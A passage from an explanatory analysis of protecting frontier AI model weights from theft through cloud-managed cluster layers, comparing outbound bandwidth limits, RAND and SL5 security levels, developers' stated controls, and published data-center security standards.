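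If the managed layer enforces the limit on outbound data, an attacker who compromises that layer may be able to remove the limit when it is most needed. The attacker might also falsify the traffic records so that the developer believes the limit is still working. On HyperPod, the limit might also miss data that AWS's agent sends over its own connection.

RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, for instance a cable that can only carry data slowly. Software couldn't make the cable faster, so an attacker who controlled every computer in the cluster would still have to send someone to the building or smuggle out a disk. The developer could also test the barrier without relying on the provider's records by running software inside the protected area that continually tries to contact an outside computer, as RAND recommends.

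Slow cables are hard to combine with ordinary managed orchestration. A 25 kbit/s cable shared among 500 machines gives each one only 50 bits a second. By default, each kubelet sends the API server a message every ten seconds to confirm that its machine is still working, and even these messages would exceed the available bandwidth. The control plane, checkpoint storage and detailed monitoring would therefore have to be inside the protected area. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide SL4 storage, though a specially designed service might.

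In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues also call for a physical limit on the data leaving the Weight Enclave, an isolated area for every system that can read the weights. The limit is meant to hold even if all other defenses fail and nobody notices the attack. They acknowledge that it only works if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave. Developers can reduce those results, for example by sending out a summary of an experiment instead of its full output.

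Each Weight Enclave has to fit in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. This is a serious drawback for developers that train one model across several sites. The sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and a full set can be as large as the weights themselves. A connection fast enough for the gradients would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that sites could exchange gradients on disks once a day, and they list the problem as an open question.

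### The dispute over rate limits

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems that can read the weights. Some considered it an extremely useful defense that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Part of the disagreement may come from people having different systems in mind. A training cluster mainly needs to send out progress measurements, as long as its checkpoints stay inside. A cluster that answers users' questions has to send out every answer. If it produces a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, it needs 32 Mbit/s, which is enough to copy 2 TB in less than six days. A low limit on outbound data is therefore much more practical for training than for a popular service, and a developer should keep the two on separate networks.

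A limit on outbound data can be useful if it gives the security team an extra week to notice an intruder, even though a patient attacker may find a connection it does not cover. The limit fails when nobody investigates the alerts, or when the developer keeps raising it to accommodate new tools.

RAND describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is about 890. Its SL5 limit of 50 GB a month amounts to 30% of a 2 TB model in a year, six times the share allowed at SL4. SL5 is not really looser, though, because several people must review each transfer and the SL4 rules still apply. The comparison still shows why a limit should depend on the size of the model.

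Some developers say they use such controls. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced two-person authorization for access to model weights and "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said it required several people to approve access to stored weights and let its research environment connect only to approved internet destinations.

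OpenAI's rule limits where data can go, while Anthropic's limits how fast it can leave. If a list of approved destinations includes all of a public storage service, a thief could send the weights to their own bucket there. Neither company's announcement gives a speed or explains what the provider could override, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Thiergart estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind.

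### What the standards ask for

The documents that cover the managed layer differ in legal force and in their assumptions about who runs the cluster. The table lists their most relevant requirements.

| Document | Status | Who runs the cluster | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Voluntary benchmark | The developer, possibly on a cloud provider's hardware | Two-person approval; no third-party service with access to weights; restricted interfaces |
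| RAND, SL4 | Voluntary benchmark | The developer, possibly with a specialized cloud service | Hardware limits on output; logs protected by hardware; delayed code changes |
| RAND, SL5 | Voluntary benchmark, not yet attainable in 2024 | The developer | Fully isolated network, or weights locked inside special hardware |
| SL5 Standard | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Mainly the developer, including in outside data centers | No external network; dual authorization; physical bandwidth limit |
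| Foundation for American Innovation | Policy analysis, February 2026 | The data center's single owner | Isolated management network; strong protection for checkpoint storage |
| Nvidia | Supplier's requirements, binding only where a contract says so | A cloud provider with tenants | Private API servers; multifactor login for administrators; restricted BMC network |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published specification, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | A platform that may have several tenants | Least privilege; no remote root access; separate keys for each tenant; protected logs |
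| NIST SP 800-223 | Final guidance, 2024, voluntary for private companies | A computing center with its own administrators | A separate, restricted zone for management |

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that widely used security standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training. For example, many assume that a company can inspect traffic as it crosses the network. That may be infeasible between accelerators, which exchange far more data than inspection equipment can handle.

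The Foundation for American Innovation warns that compromising the management systems could give an attacker control across a whole cluster, and wants owners to protect them as "Tier-0", the most sensitive part of the network. It recommends starting with NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 Standard does. But it considered only data centers with one owner and one tenant, which leaves out the case where a developer owns the weights and a cloud provider runs the software that can reach them.

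NIST's guidance for high-performance computing, SP 800-223, has a similar limitation. It divides a supercomputer into zones for user access, management, computation and storage, and restricts the management zone to administrators. This would protect a training cluster from its ordinary users, but SP 800-223 offers less guidance on protecting it from an administrator who works for another company. NIST published a draft of a companion set of detailed controls, SP 800-234, in 2025.

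Nvidia's requirements are written for a provider serving customers. They require control planes to be separated from tenants, which protects the provider's systems from a malicious customer and customers from each other. They do not require the provider to prevent its own control plane from accessing a tenant's weights. ETSI's separate keys for each tenant could help prevent that access, but only if the provider's software cannot use the keys freely.

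A developer that wants protection from its provider's managed layer has to negotiate for it. The contract could list every provider identity with root access to the worker nodes, entitle the developer to its own copy of the logs, and require the provider to give notice before adding another connection out of the cluster. It could also let the developer test the limit on outbound data while the training job is running.
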